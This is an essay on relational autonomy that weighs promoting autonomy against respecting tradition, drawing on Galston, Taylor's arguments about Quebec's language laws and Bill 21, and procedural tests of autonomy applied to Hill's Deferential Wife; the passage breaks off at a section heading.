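# Relational autonomy and the choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition

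## The choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition

Moral philosophers mostly use "autonomy" to mean self-direction, or acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Accounts of relational autonomy hold that a person's autonomy depends on, or partly consists in, her social relationships and conditions. Feminist philosophers have developed most of these accounts since the 1980s, in reply to an older picture of the autonomous person as someone who needs nobody. The accounts matter to anyone who gives advice, because many people who seek it live within a tradition (a way of life with shared norms, practices and authorities that a community hands down) and leave some of their decisions to others in it.

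Suppose an adult woman writes to an AI assistant about an offer of a job abroad. She explains that her parents and her religious teacher will decide whether she takes it, and she asks for help writing to the employer to decline.

An adviser with an autonomy-promoting stance tries to strengthen people's capacity to examine and revise the way they live. An assistant taking this stance would ask, before writing the letter, whether she wants the job, whether her parents know what she thinks of it, and whether the employer might wait another week. An adviser with a choice-respecting stance helps people live by the ways of life they already hold, without questioning how they came to hold them. An assistant taking this stance would write a courteous refusal, and might ask only how much of the reason she wants to share with the employer.

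Both policies are open to objection. The first adviser treats her obedience as a symptom, and he would be unlikely to ask the same questions of someone who turned the job down over the salary. The second adviser may be helping people who pressured her into refusing. We can't tell from her message which worry is closer to the truth, because she doesn't say whether she ever wanted to go, whether she asked her elders to decide, or what would happen if she disobeyed. Asking her is not in itself paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for her own good. It would become paternalism if the assistant withheld the letter until she gave the answers it hoped for.

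Careers officers, doctors and social workers face the same difficulty. Political philosophers have debated a larger version for decades, in which a state takes the place of the adviser and a religious minority takes the place of the family.

### A liberalism of autonomy and a liberalism of diversity

The American political theorist William Galston distinguished two historical forms of liberalism. According to Beem's (2003) review of Galston's book *Liberal Pluralism*, Enlightenment liberalism prizes freedom as the condition of human achievement and self-expression. The other form is a legacy of the period after the Reformation, when the task was to keep citizens of rival faiths from killing each other, and it treats individual self-expression as only one understanding of the good life. Galston favoured the second, writing that "Properly understood, liberalism is about the protection of legitimate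 diversity" (quoted in Green's review of the book).

Galston bases this on value pluralism, which he took from Isaiah Berlin. On this view, good and bad are objective, but the goods of human life differ in kind and nobody can rank them all. No single way of life is therefore best for everyone, not even a life of constant self-examination. *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* defends expressive liberty, a presumption that individuals and groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. A state that wants to restrict this liberty bears the burden of proof, which it can often meet, for instance to keep public order or to stop a cult that practises human sacrifice. Groups need not run themselves on liberal lines, but they must leave their members a right to exit that is effective as well as formal.

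In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, the political theorist Daniel Weinstock calls the two camps autonomy liberals and toleration liberals, and describes a narrower disagreement than either side's slogans suggest. Both accept that a life of obedience to religious authority can be good. Autonomy liberals require that the person chose that life, or at least assented without coercion to what tradition handed her. Toleration liberals don't require this, because they think a way of life can have value for someone who has never reflected on it and endorsed it.

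Autonomy liberals and toleration liberals disagree about what the state should do. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Autonomy liberals tend to regret such exemptions, while toleration liberals tend to welcome them. When a community limits the education and work open to its women, autonomy liberals tend to want the state to step in. Toleration liberals tend to think there is no wrong for the state to correct as long as the women can leave.

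The adviser's two stances resemble these two liberalisms, but only loosely, because advice is less coercive than law. Galston defines tolerance as a refusal to impose one's views through the coercive power of the state, and he adds that it is compatible with moral criticism and persuasion. A toleration liberal could therefore ask the woman whether she wants the job, and an autonomy liberal could write her letter in good conscience once he believed that she had assented freely. They would still start differently, since the toleration liberal would accept her deference until he found reason to doubt it, while the autonomy liberal would first look for some sign of her own endorsement.

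Galston's starting point has drawn several objections. At the panel discussion recorded in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), the political theorist Stephen Macedo argued that value pluralism cannot support a standing presumption in favour of diversity. He said that nearly everyone already grants that parents, children and the state each have legitimate claims, and that pluralism does not settle how to weigh them. Green objects that Galston stretches the ideal of people leading their own lives to cover some people leading other people's lives for them. Green distinguishes, for example, between leaving school and removing someone else from school. The woman with the job offer fits neither case neatly, because she is an adult and asks for the refusal herself, but says the decision belongs to others.

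Weinstock doubts that the two liberalisms can stay apart. A value pluralist must be able to tell real values from sham ones, or pluralism becomes relativism, the view that people's values merely reflect their tastes or upbringing. If people's values were as fixed as their height, they could not draw that distinction, and we could not explain why some people convert. Weinstock concludes that valuing anything requires some autonomy, and he expects each side to concede enough to the other that the line between them may blur. If he is right, the choice between the stances is less stark than it looked. But his argument still concerns one person and her relation to her values, and the feminist philosophers questioned that picture of the person.

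### The self apart from its relationships

Feminist critics objected to an ideal of self-sufficiency. Immanuel Kant had described the autonomous will as one that gives itself the moral law, uninfluenced by its particular desires. In the twentieth century, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist critics found in both an "atomistic" self, abstracted from the social relations in which actual people live. They also objected to the related ideal of the self-made man. If becoming autonomous means rejecting close relationships, then women who value such relationships lose the standing and advantages of being called autonomous.

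Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, retells two stories from this literature that illustrate the complaint. The painter Paul Gauguin left his wife and children to pursue his art, and admirers saw this as an expression of his autonomy, but few of them dwelt on how much his art had depended on his family's support. When Nora leaves her home and children in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, her husband reminds her that she is before all else a wife and a mother. Lee concludes that women suffer more than men for this kind of independence, and that the ideal itself is mistaken because it treats care and loyalty as reducing a person's agency.

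The psychologist Carol Gilligan had raised a related objection to theories of moral growth, in which, she wrote, "separation itself becomes the model and the measure of growth" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*). She did not explain how autonomy might differ from separation, but later feminists took up that task.

Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000) collected much of their work in *Relational autonomy*. The editors' introduction contains the definition most later writers start from. As Baumann (2008) quotes it, relational accounts share the conviction that "persons are socially embedded" and that their identities form within social relationships and are shaped by race, class, gender and ethnicity.

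Mackenzie and Stoljar were writing about theories of autonomy, not about advisers, but their point counts against both stances. The autonomy-promoting adviser tends to imagine that the woman has a wish of her own underneath the wishes of her parents and her teacher, and that his questions will bring it out. The choice-respecting adviser tends to treat her way of life as already settled before the conversation, so that the only decent thing to do is leave it alone. Both separate the person from her relationships and take the adviser's job to be deciding how much the relationships should count. If the relationships helped to form her, an adviser cannot separate her from them so neatly.

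The force of this objection depends on what "relational" means. In a weak sense, calling autonomy relational means only that it doesn't require self-sufficiency, so someone can be autonomous while having close relationships and caring a great deal about them. This is enough to correct a crude version of the autonomy-promoting stance, which counts it against the woman merely that she consults her parents, but it doesn't challenge the choice-respecting stance.

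In the strong sense, "relational" means that history and social position shape who people are from the start. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor had similarly argued that people need a certain kind of society to be self-determining. The strong sense raises a problem for an adviser who wants to respect the woman's choice. If relationships form people, then bad relationships form them too, and the essays that Mackenzie and Stoljar collected examine how oppression can damage the capacity for autonomy through a person's self-worth, memory and imagination. The woman's request may be sincere and still reflect such damage, or it may not reflect it at all, and an adviser cannot tell which from the strong sense of the word alone.

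Lee observes that no theory of autonomy, feminist or otherwise, seriously denies that human beings are social. Baumann reports that by 2008 most theories were relational in Mackenzie and Stoljar's broad sense, and that the open question had become which social conditions matter and how. Agreement that people are social therefore settles very little, and the disagreements that matter are among relational accounts.

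### Three distinctions among accounts of autonomy

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person reached or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. If a man thinks hard about his vocation and enters a monastery under a vow of obedience, his choice is autonomous, and so is the choice of a man who thinks equally hard and leaves. Many feminists favour this neutrality about content because it respects the variety of women's lives. It also separates whether a choice is someone's own from whether it is right, which gives the person choosing some protection against paternalism. The drawback is that a person who has absorbed a low opinion of herself may endorse it on reflection, and the account may then count choices based on it as autonomous.

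Substantive accounts include values in the definition of autonomy. On strong versions, some choices cannot be autonomous. Nobody could autonomously prefer to be a slave, for example, however long she had thought about it. Weak versions rule out no particular choice but require certain attitudes, such as self-respect. On these versions, a woman who defers to her brother about money because he is an accountant might be autonomous, but she would not be if she deferred because she thought her own opinions worthless.

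On causal accounts of relational autonomy, relationships help or hinder the development of autonomy. For example, a teacher who keeps asking a pupil for her reasons makes her more likely to grow up able to give them. On constitutive accounts, relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is. If autonomous choice requires a good range of significant options, a woman in a town with a single employer does not choose her work autonomously, however well she can reflect. The two kinds of account can therefore imply opposite conclusions about the same person. Someone who grew up under oppressive norms but can still think critically can be fully autonomous on most causal accounts, but on a constitutive account she is not autonomous if a required social condition is missing.

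The constitutive claim about autonomy is easy to confuse with the strong sense of "relational", which is a claim about persons. The philosopher John Christman accepts that social elements constitute the self but still offers a procedural test, on which a person is autonomous if sustained reflection on how she came by a trait would not alienate her from it. Most procedural accounts are causally relational, but the philosopher Andrea Westlund's account includes an interpersonal condition for autonomy while remaining neutral about content.

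Lastly, autonomy may describe a single choice or a whole life. Harry Frankfurt, whose work in the 1970s set off much of the modern debate, focused on particular desires. On his account, someone who wants a slice of cake, and also wants that desire to move her, is autonomous in eating it. Gerald Dworkin replied that autonomy is a capacity people exercise over time to ask whether they accept the reasons they act on, and to change them if they do not. Diana Meyers similarly distinguishes deciding well in particular situations from deciding the large questions of a life. A girl whose family brings her up to see marriage as her only future may later run a household with great judgement without ever having asked whether she wanted one. The monk is the reverse case, since the decision to enter may be wholly his own but commit him to decades of living under other people's orders.

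If people become self-directing through their relationships, as the relational objection holds, then helping the woman speak frankly with her parents could serve both her autonomy and her tradition. But the philosopher Beate Rössler, whom Lee quotes, notes that relationships can be an obstacle to autonomy as well as a condition of it. Someone then has to judge which relationships support autonomy, and the woman, her parents, her teacher and the adviser may not share a standard for doing so. Does the relational objection remove the choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition, or does the same choice return in deciding which relationships support autonomy and who should judge them?

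## Quebec's language laws and Charles Taylor's argument that free choice needs a culture

In his 1979 essay "Atomism", Charles Taylor argued that if people become self-directing only with the help of a society, then anyone who values autonomy may already have a reason to support that society. By atomism he meant political theories that start with individuals and their rights, and treat belonging to a society as something individuals take on for their own purposes. His main contemporary target was the libertarian Robert Nozick, who begins *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the rights of individuals and asks how much room they leave for a state.

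### The argument of "Atomism"

Taylor first argues that ascribing a right to someone affirms the worth of a capacity they have. A libertarian who holds that people have a right to choose their religion or their work does not think that stones have this right, because stones cannot form a plan of life and act on it. He ascribes the right to people because they can, and because he believes that this capacity deserves respect.

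Someone who affirms the worth of a capacity must care whether people acquire it. Suppose a man defends everyone's right to choose a religion on the ground that their ability to choose is valuable, but does not care if schools leave children too ignorant to compare religions. Even if he never interferes with the choices those children later make, it is hard to believe that he values their ability to choose. Taylor concludes that he ought to foster that ability in other people as well as in himself.

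Taylor next argues that nobody starts life able to choose in this way. Children need a language in which to compare ways of living, and they need to grow up among people who think such choices are theirs to make. He thinks families can supply this only because they belong to a wider civilisation with universities, law courts, newspapers and elected assemblies. The free individual of the West, he wrote, "is only what he is by virtue of the whole society" that brought him up.

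Anyone who asserts the right therefore has an obligation to help sustain a society of this kind. They cannot treat their rights as basic and their duties to society as optional, because both rest on the worth of the same capacity.

A libertarian could try to avoid Taylor's argument from the start by grounding rights in something that needs no society to develop, such as the ability to feel pain. Taylor considered this reply. The ability to feel pain explains why it is wrong to torture someone, but not why it would be wrong to run her whole life for her without hurting her, which is the wrong libertarians care most about.

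The move from respecting a capacity to fostering it is easier to doubt. The philosopher James Nickel, in *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (2010), reads Taylor as claiming that anyone who grounds rights in autonomy must think it morally obligatory to develop autonomy. This seems too strong as a general principle. We can think it wrong to stop a gifted pianist from playing without thinking that she must practise, or that her neighbours must pay for her lessons. Taylor can answer that self-direction differs from other talents because the libertarian rests all his other claims on it. Taylor also needs only a modest duty, because once the libertarian admits that he should do something to keep the ability from dying out, he can no longer treat his ties to society as optional.

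Even if every step of Taylor's argument holds, it requires people to sustain only a society that brings up its members to choose, and many traditions do not try to do this. If a community takes its daughters out of school at twelve so that they will never compare its ways with anyone else's, the argument gives nobody a duty to help that community continue, and it may give outsiders a reason to want the girls back in school. It therefore tends to support the view of the autonomy liberals, who regret the exemption that the Amish won in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

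The argument also gives no reason to prefer one free society over another. People can learn to choose for themselves in French or in English, so a French-speaking Quebecker who moved to Toronto and raised her children in English would still meet the duty Taylor assigns to libertarians, provided she did her part to sustain a free society there.

Taylor's argument gives someone advising the woman with the job offer a reason to examine her tradition before treating it as opposed to her autonomy. If her religious teacher taught her to read, argue and weigh reasons, he gave her some of the ability that an adviser promoting autonomy hopes to strengthen. The argument does not justify his teaching if he taught her that asking questions is disobedience.

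Critics came to call "Atomism" and two books of the early 1980s communitarian. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel objected that Rawls's theory assumes a person who stands apart from all her aims and could give up any of them. He argued that some loyalties partly make people who they are, so people discover them rather than choose them. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people understand their lives as stories, each of which begins inside the story of a family, a city or a trade. He allowed that people may rebel against what they inherit, and he thought that a tradition in good order includes a continuing argument about its own purposes. Liberals have to accept less to agree with Taylor's argument in "Atomism", because it starts from the value they already place on free choice. It therefore supports a community only as far as the community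 serves free choice, whereas Sandel and MacIntyre can defend an attachment because of its place in someone's life.

### Identity formed in dialogue

Taylor's later work came closer to Sandel. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he asks how people come to have an identity, by which he means their understanding of who they are and what matters to them. Since the eighteenth century, he says, many people have believed that each person has an original way of being human and must find it within themselves. He thinks this ideal is worth keeping but that the usual picture of how to live up to it is wrong. People define themselves in languages they learn from others, including those of art, gesture and love.

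Taylor adds that we keep using the languages with other people after we have learned them. We work out who we are in dialogue with the people who matter to us, and sometimes in struggle against what they want to see in us. Our conversation with our parents continues within us after they die. He considers the objection that we should use relationships to fulfil ourselves but not to define ourselves. He replies that we can enjoy some goods only in common with people we love, and that if some of what I value most is open to me only through another person, she becomes part of my identity. In his view, even a hermit is in dialogue with God, and a solitary artist addresses an audience that may not exist yet.

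Like the strong sense of "relational", this claim is about persons, and an adviser cannot tell from it whether the woman's deference is autonomous. A daughter who obeys and a daughter who leaves home in anger have both formed their identities in dialogue with the same parents.

Taylor acknowledges that the dialogue can do damage. If the people around someone keep showing her a demeaning picture of herself, she may come to believe it. He cites the feminist argument that women in patriarchal societies have learned to see themselves as inferior, so they may be unable to use new opportunities even after outward obstacles are removed. He concludes that recognition is "a vital human need" and that refusing it can be a form of oppression.

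Groups make this demand as well as individuals, and in their case Taylor finds two kinds of politics in conflict. A politics of equal dignity gives every citizen the same rights. Under a politics of difference, the state acknowledges what is distinctive about a group, which may mean treating its members differently. He uses Quebec, his own province, to ask whether a liberal state can do this.

### French in schools, businesses and shop signs

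Quebec is a mostly French-speaking province on a mostly English-speaking continent. Taylor describes three of its language laws as they stood around 1990. One kept francophone and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, though Canadian anglophones still could. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. A third banned commercial signs in any language other than French.

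The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign law, but the judges accepted that Quebec could reasonably require French on every sign if it allowed other languages beside it. Quebec re-enacted the ban by invoking the notwithstanding clause, a provision of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that lets a legislature override certain rights for a limited period. In 1993 it allowed other languages back onto commercial signs, as long as French stood out.

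The school law restricted some of the people whose language it protected. A French-speaking mother who wanted her son to attend an English school, perhaps so that he could later work anywhere on the continent, could not send him to one, although her anglophone neighbour could send her own son.

The Meech Lake accord, a proposed constitutional amendment, made these laws a national dispute. It would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society" and made this a basis for interpreting the Charter. According to Taylor, opponents in English Canada feared that pursuing collective goals such as the survival of French would violate individual rights. They also thought it discriminatory for a government to adopt the goals of one national group when some of its citizens belong to others. The accord failed in 1990.

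Taylor took these worries seriously and traced them to a principle that the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin had stated in his essay "Liberalism" (1978). On Dworkin's view, a liberal society takes no position on what makes a life good, because officially favouring one view would treat the views of those who disagree as worth less. It unites its citizens around a commitment to treat one another fairly. Taylor calls this kind of liberalism procedural, in a sense unrelated to procedural accounts of autonomy. Quebec's governments broke the principle because they took it as given that the survival and flourishing of French culture is good.

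Taylor thinks a procedural liberal cannot defend the laws by treating French as a resource that people might want to use, like clean air. That argument would justify bilingual services, which make French available to those who choose it. But Quebec wanted to make sure that there would still be people who wanted to speak French. Its policies therefore "actively seek to create members of the community", which cannot be described as a service to people who already exist.

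Taylor proposes that a society may organise itself around a shared good and still be liberal, as long as it respects those who do not share the good and protects everyone's fundamental rights. He counts life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion among the rights that no government should ever infringe. He does not include the right to put up a shop sign in the language of one's choice, which he thinks a government may restrict for a strong reason. This brings him close to perfectionism, the view that some ways of life are better than others and that a state may promote them for that reason, although Quebec was promoting a language in which people could live in many different ways.

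Taylor's argument is weakest in its defense of the value of cultural survival. He asks what could be more legitimate than wanting one's identity never to be lost, and he says he endorses the more hospitable kind of liberalism, although he cannot argue for it there. His other arguments do not easily supply the missing defense. "Atomism" shows at most that people should sustain some society that fosters free choice. The argument about dialogue gives present-day French speakers a strong claim to go on living in French, because their identities took shape in it, but that reason does not apply to the great-grandchildren whom the policy is supposed to make into French speakers, since they do not have identities yet.

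### What future generations owe a culture

Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, defends minority cultures without giving up liberal neutrality. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) he argues that people choose among options that their culture makes available and meaningful to them, so they need a secure culture in order to choose at all. If members of a minority risk losing their culture through no choice of their own, equality may require giving them extra resources or special rights.

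Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a given time. In the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, French-speaking Quebeckers rejected much of the Catholic Church's authority. On his account, their culture changed its character but continued to exist. A policy to preserve the context in which they made their choices would have protected their language and schools, but it would not have protected the Church from people who had stopped obeying it.

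Taylor replies in a footnote that this reasoning may work for people who now live in a threatened culture and can flourish only there, but that it does not justify measures meant to secure the culture for indefinite future generations. French Canadians have long used *la survivance* to mean survival in this second sense. Taylor seems right about what they wanted. If their grandchildren, well educated and under no pressure, gradually came to prefer English, Kymlicka would have no obvious ground for complaint, but the supporters of *survivance* would have lost what they were fighting for. This difference helps Taylor only if one generation may properly decide for the next that the culture must continue.

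*Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994) republished Taylor's essay with new replies, two of which deny this. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that Taylor has misdescribed the liberalism he rejects. Habermas says that people are autonomous as citizens only if they can see themselves as authors of the laws they live under, and that citizens who make laws together inevitably bring their own sense of who they are to those laws, as when they choose an official language. So a self-governing Quebec could give French a public role without a special theory of collective rights, as long as it did not privilege one way of life at the expense of others.

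Habermas objects to any guarantee that a culture will survive. Ecologists can protect a species without asking its members, but a culture survives when the people who grow up in it are convinced to continue it. A state can make this possible through subsidies, self-administration and other protections. If it guaranteed the result, it would take away the members' freedom to accept or reject their culture, and he thinks a culture needs this freedom to stay alive. Even a secure majority culture keeps its vitality by changing, sometimes to the point of breaking with its traditions.

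Taylor has a good answer to part of this. The language laws did not guarantee that later generations would speak French, because a child who went to a French school could still learn English, leave the province or grow up to vote against the laws. Families may also drift towards English without rejecting French. If each family chooses an English school because employers want English, together they may bring about the decline of a language that most of them would have liked to keep, and a law can prevent that decline, which nobody chose. But this answer works best where most of those affected would accept the law, and it is less convincing to the immigrant parents whom the school rule also bound.

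Anthony Appiah, who wrote the other reply, agrees with Taylor that a state may pursue some collective goals, but denies that survival through indefinite generations is one of them. He points out that French Canadians want their own descendants to carry on the culture, and would not be satisfied if someone paid strangers to speak French and keep up Quebec's customs on an island in the South Pacific. He compares this to parents of Indian origin in Britain wanting to arrange marriages for daughters who resist. Liberals side with the daughters because they care about the daughters' autonomy, and Appiah sees no reason to think differently when a whole generation tries to impose a form of life on the next.

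On education, Appiah accepts that identity forms in dialogue, and he denies that a child has a ready-made self that would emerge if adults left her alone. Adults have to help children make themselves, and the adults' own values have to guide that help. This weakens the comparison with arranged marriage. The daughter already has wishes that her parents would override, while a five-year-old has no settled view about the language of her schooling, and any school will shape the view she later forms. Taylor can add that a language determines much less of a woman's life than a marriage does, since a pupil can use her French to attack everything the government of Quebec stands for.

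Appiah's other objection applies beyond Quebec. Large collective identities, such as being black, gay or a woman, come with what he calls scripts, stories that people use to plan and make sense of their lives. After the civil rights era, black and gay Americans replaced scripts of self-hatred with scripts of pride. Appiah, who says he counts in America as a gay black man, much prefers the new scripts, but he doesn't want others to expect him to follow them. He would like to be free to treat his colour and sexuality as personal matters, and he worries that the new demands may replace "one kind of tyranny with another". He thinks requiring "ethnically" francophone parents to have their children taught in French goes too far in the same way.

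The objection has some force, because the school law did sort parents by the group they came from. But the law also sent immigrants' children to French schools, which does not fit Appiah's picture of a people preoccupied with its own descendants. Taylor could say that Quebec was recruiting speakers of a common public language, not telling anyone how a proper Québécois should live.

The idea of a script is more troubling in the case of the woman with the job offer. When relatives and teachers recognise her as a good daughter of their community, they may also be telling her what a good daughter does about a job abroad. Taylor is right that she needs their recognition. But an adviser who is too quick to recognise her as a typical member of her tradition may make it harder for her to live differently while still belonging to it.

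### Taylor and the ban on religious symbols

In 2007 the Quebec government asked Taylor and the sociologist Gérard Bouchard to lead a commission on how far public institutions should accommodate religious and cultural minorities. Their report recommended that state employees with coercive powers, such as judges, police officers and prison guards, should not wear religious symbols at work.

Taylor later withdrew his support for this recommendation. By then, successive governments had proposed to go much further, and in 2019 he appeared before a legislative committee to oppose Bill 21, which extended the ban to schoolteachers. Le Journal de Montréal's *Signes religieux interdits chez les enseignants* (2019) reported that he said his report was based on the principle that institutions must be neutral and individuals free. He thought the bill would do much less harm if it covered only officials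 with coercive powers. He had hoped politicians would treat the recommendation as a limit, and complained that they had used it as a springboard. He also asked what was feminist about freeing women by denying them work in the profession they had trained for.

That last remark was aimed at people who supported the bill to promote women's autonomy. A ban on headscarves for teachers may protect a woman whose family presses her to wear one, but it applies equally to a woman who wears one out of conviction, and forces her to choose between her faith and her teaching job.

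Taylor's opposition to Bill 21 is consistent with his defence of the language laws. In both cases Quebec pursued a collective goal with deep roots in its history. However, his 1992 list of fundamental rights includes the free practice of religion but not the choice of language on shop signs. Defenders of Bill 21 can reply that the state may ask its officials to look neutral while on duty, and that teachers remain free to practise their religion elsewhere. Taylor's list does not settle this, because he names the rights without saying how far each extends.

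The notwithstanding clause, which once kept the sign law in force, also protects Bill 21. Quebec invoked it when it passed the law in June 2019, before anyone had challenged it in court. A trial judge upheld most of the law but exempted English-language school boards. According to CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*, the province's Court of Appeal then removed that exemption, relying on a 1988 Supreme Court precedent that made the clause easy to use.

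The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. According to the law firm Torys in *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), all seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly invoked the clause. All seven also struck down one provision, which would have required members of the legislature to work with their faces uncovered. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that the law fits Quebec's "legitimate and historical desire to ensure state secularism" (quoted in CityNews, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law*, 2026).

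The court divided closely on other points. Four judges held that courts may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the clause keeps it in force. Three of them would have made such a declaration about Bill 21, but the fourth, Justice Martin, thought it unnecessary because she would have struck down the ban on symbols. She and two colleagues relied on section 28 of the Charter, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women and which the clause cannot override. They found that the ban falls disproportionately on Muslim women. The other four judges held that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights and cannot invalidate a law by itself.

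The chair of the English Montreal School Board, which led the challenge, called the judgment "the end of the legal road" and said the board would keep lobbying politicians, CityNews reported. That may be difficult because voters had elected a Parti Québécois government a few weeks earlier. According to The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law*, the party has promised to widen the restrictions on religion in public institutions. Each use of the notwithstanding clause lasts five years, and Quebec last renewed it for Bill 21 in 2024, so the legislature must decide in 2029 whether to renew it again. If it does not, opponents can return to court to claim the rights that the clause now suspends.

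## The deferential wife: can deferring to others be one's own choice?

Opponents of Bill 21 could point to teachers who wear a headscarf out of conviction, and its supporters could ask how those teachers came to hold that conviction. Philosophers of autonomy have for decades asked a similar question about an invented character called the Deferential Wife. The American philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) introduced her in *Servility and self-respect*, an essay first published in an issue of The Monist (1973) on women's liberation.

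The wife dresses to suit her husband's taste, invites the people he likes to see, and has sex when he wants it. If he finds a better job in another city, she moves there willingly and gives little thought to the friends she leaves behind. Hill rules out the ordinary explanations for her conduct. She loves her husband, but love alone does not explain it. She is happy, but she does not serve him in order to be happy. Nor have they agreed that, say, he will defer to her about money and she to him about where they live. She rarely forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. In the passage Garnett quotes at length in *Ghost-Written Lives*, she is "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

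Hill asked whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. The submissive housewife seemed to him morally defective in some way, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see who has a right to complain. He answered by reviving the idea, which he admitted was unfashionable, that people have duties to themselves. *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill, 2012) restates his view that one way to lack self-respect is to fail to appreciate one's equal basic rights as a human being, either because one does not know of them or because one values them too little. *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (Stark, 1997) summarises Hill's view as being that this failure violates a duty to oneself.

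On this diagnosis, two wives can act the same way even though only one of them is servile. Both might follow their husbands to a new city. One knows she has an equal say and agrees to go because she can write her novels anywhere. The other goes because it has never occurred to her that her wishes might count.

Hill's diagnosis leaves open whether the servile wife's choice is her own, since people can fail in a duty by their own choice, as a man does when he knowingly ruins his health. An adviser has to treat the two possibilities differently. If her deference is her own, an adviser who argues against it is criticising her values, which he may do openly, as he would with anyone. If it is not her own, an adviser who helps her carry out her husband's wishes may be helping only the husband.

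### Three procedural tests

Philosophers who use the Deferential Wife to test accounts of autonomy have to leave out much of real life. Garnett stipulates that she does not fear violence or a ruinous divorce, and that she is not making the best of bad options. He grants that many women in unequal relationships are doing that, and compares them to a mugging victim who hands over her purse because the mugger has left her no better option. The victim's problem lies in her situation, whereas the Deferential Wife would keep deferring even if all outside pressure disappeared, because she thinks of deference as an ideal or a duty.

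Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she also wants it to move her, and he later added that she must identify with it wholeheartedly. A woman who entertains her husband's friends but wishes she had the nerve to refuse would fail this test, while Hill's deferential wife would pass it. The philosopher Andrea Westlund, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found her remarkable partly because she seems "so unambivalent about her subservient role".

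Frankfurt's test depends only on a person's present state of mind. A well-known difficulty is that a woman would count as autonomous by this test even if a hypnotist had implanted both her wish to serve and her approval of that wish the night before.

John Christman's test avoids the difficulty by considering how the desire arose. In 1991 he held that a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. By 2009 he had restated the condition as a lack of alienation from the desire, where alienation means judging it negatively or feeling negatively about it. Suppose the wife remembers that her mother praised her for bringing her father his slippers, and that her school taught the girls to cook while the boys did algebra. She fails the test if these memories make her angry about her wish to serve,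 but passes if she feels grateful to her mother for teaching her early what makes a good wife.

Paul Benson objected that this test fails where upbringing has shaped a person most thoroughly. He describes an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends much time and money trying to acquire it. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson thinks it implausible that she would have resisted this idea even if she had noticed herself absorbing it.

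Garnett's discussion suggests a reply on Christman's behalf. People can acquire deferential values through the same education and upbringing that give them their other basic values. A girl whose parents raised her to believe in the equality of the sexes would not resist that belief either if she learned how she acquired it. If thorough upbringing disqualified the wife's values, it would disqualify the girl's too. Benson could answer that the beliefs differ because one is false and harms the person who holds it, but he would then be judging the beliefs themselves, which a procedural account does not do.

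Marilyn Friedman holds that a person is autonomous when she acts on desires she has reflected on and endorsed. On reflection, she may commit herself to a desire wholeheartedly or half-heartedly, or repudiate it. The reflection need not be deliberate or even conscious, since Friedman allows that emotions and imagination can be ways of attending to what one values. Lee adds that it must involve what Friedman calls a person's "perspectival identity", the traits and wants she cares deeply about. Someone who doesn't much care about being English does not act autonomously merely by behaving as the English do. But Hill's character cares most about being a good wife, so she passes Friedman's test more easily than many people would.

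Garnett thinks procedural accounts cannot be revised to rule out the deferential wife's autonomy. People's minds vary so much that someone could endorse any attitude, including deference, on reflection and regard it as central to who she is. Better reasoning might not change the wife's mind either. The philosopher Susan Babbitt denies that the wife is autonomous, but concedes that the wife would still choose deference if she had full information and could vividly imagine every consequence of her choice, because servility has become part of who she is.

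### Staying in an abusive marriage

Friedman applied her account to a higher-stakes case, that of a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Her preference to stay may be adaptive, meaning that it formed to fit restricted or unjust options. She may have stopped wanting to leave, without noticing, because she could see no way out.

Friedman accepts that coercion makes people's reflections a less reliable guide to what they care about, but denies that it makes them worthless. If a woman prefers to stay in her marriage because of beliefs she "really cares about", her preference is autonomous. Friedman argues that this holds even if the woman recognises that staying will give her less control over her life in future, because autonomy is one value among several and she may rank her own future autonomy below her marriage.

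Friedman thinks this woman's choice reaches a threshold of autonomy, but that she is less autonomous than women who reject "autonomy-devaluing norms" altogether. This is puzzling in an account meant to be neutral about content, because two women may reflect equally well and differ only in what they conclude.

Garnett's distinction between choosing a deferential relationship and living in one explains the ranking better. He thinks a woman's choice to defer may be perfectly autonomous even though she will have less autonomy in the life she chooses, because another person will make its decisions. The same is true of a monk who freely vows obedience. On this reading, a woman who reaches Friedman's threshold has made her own choice, but her degree of autonomy also depends on how much of her life she will direct afterwards.

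A volunteer at a women's refuge who accepted Friedman's account would have reason to believe a woman who says her marriage vows matter more to her than her safety. The volunteer would also have reason to talk to her more than once, away from her husband, because Friedman grants that fear can distort what people report about themselves. Even if the woman's choice is autonomous, the abuse is no less wrong, and others are still obliged to protect her if she asks.

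### Benson on worthiness to answer

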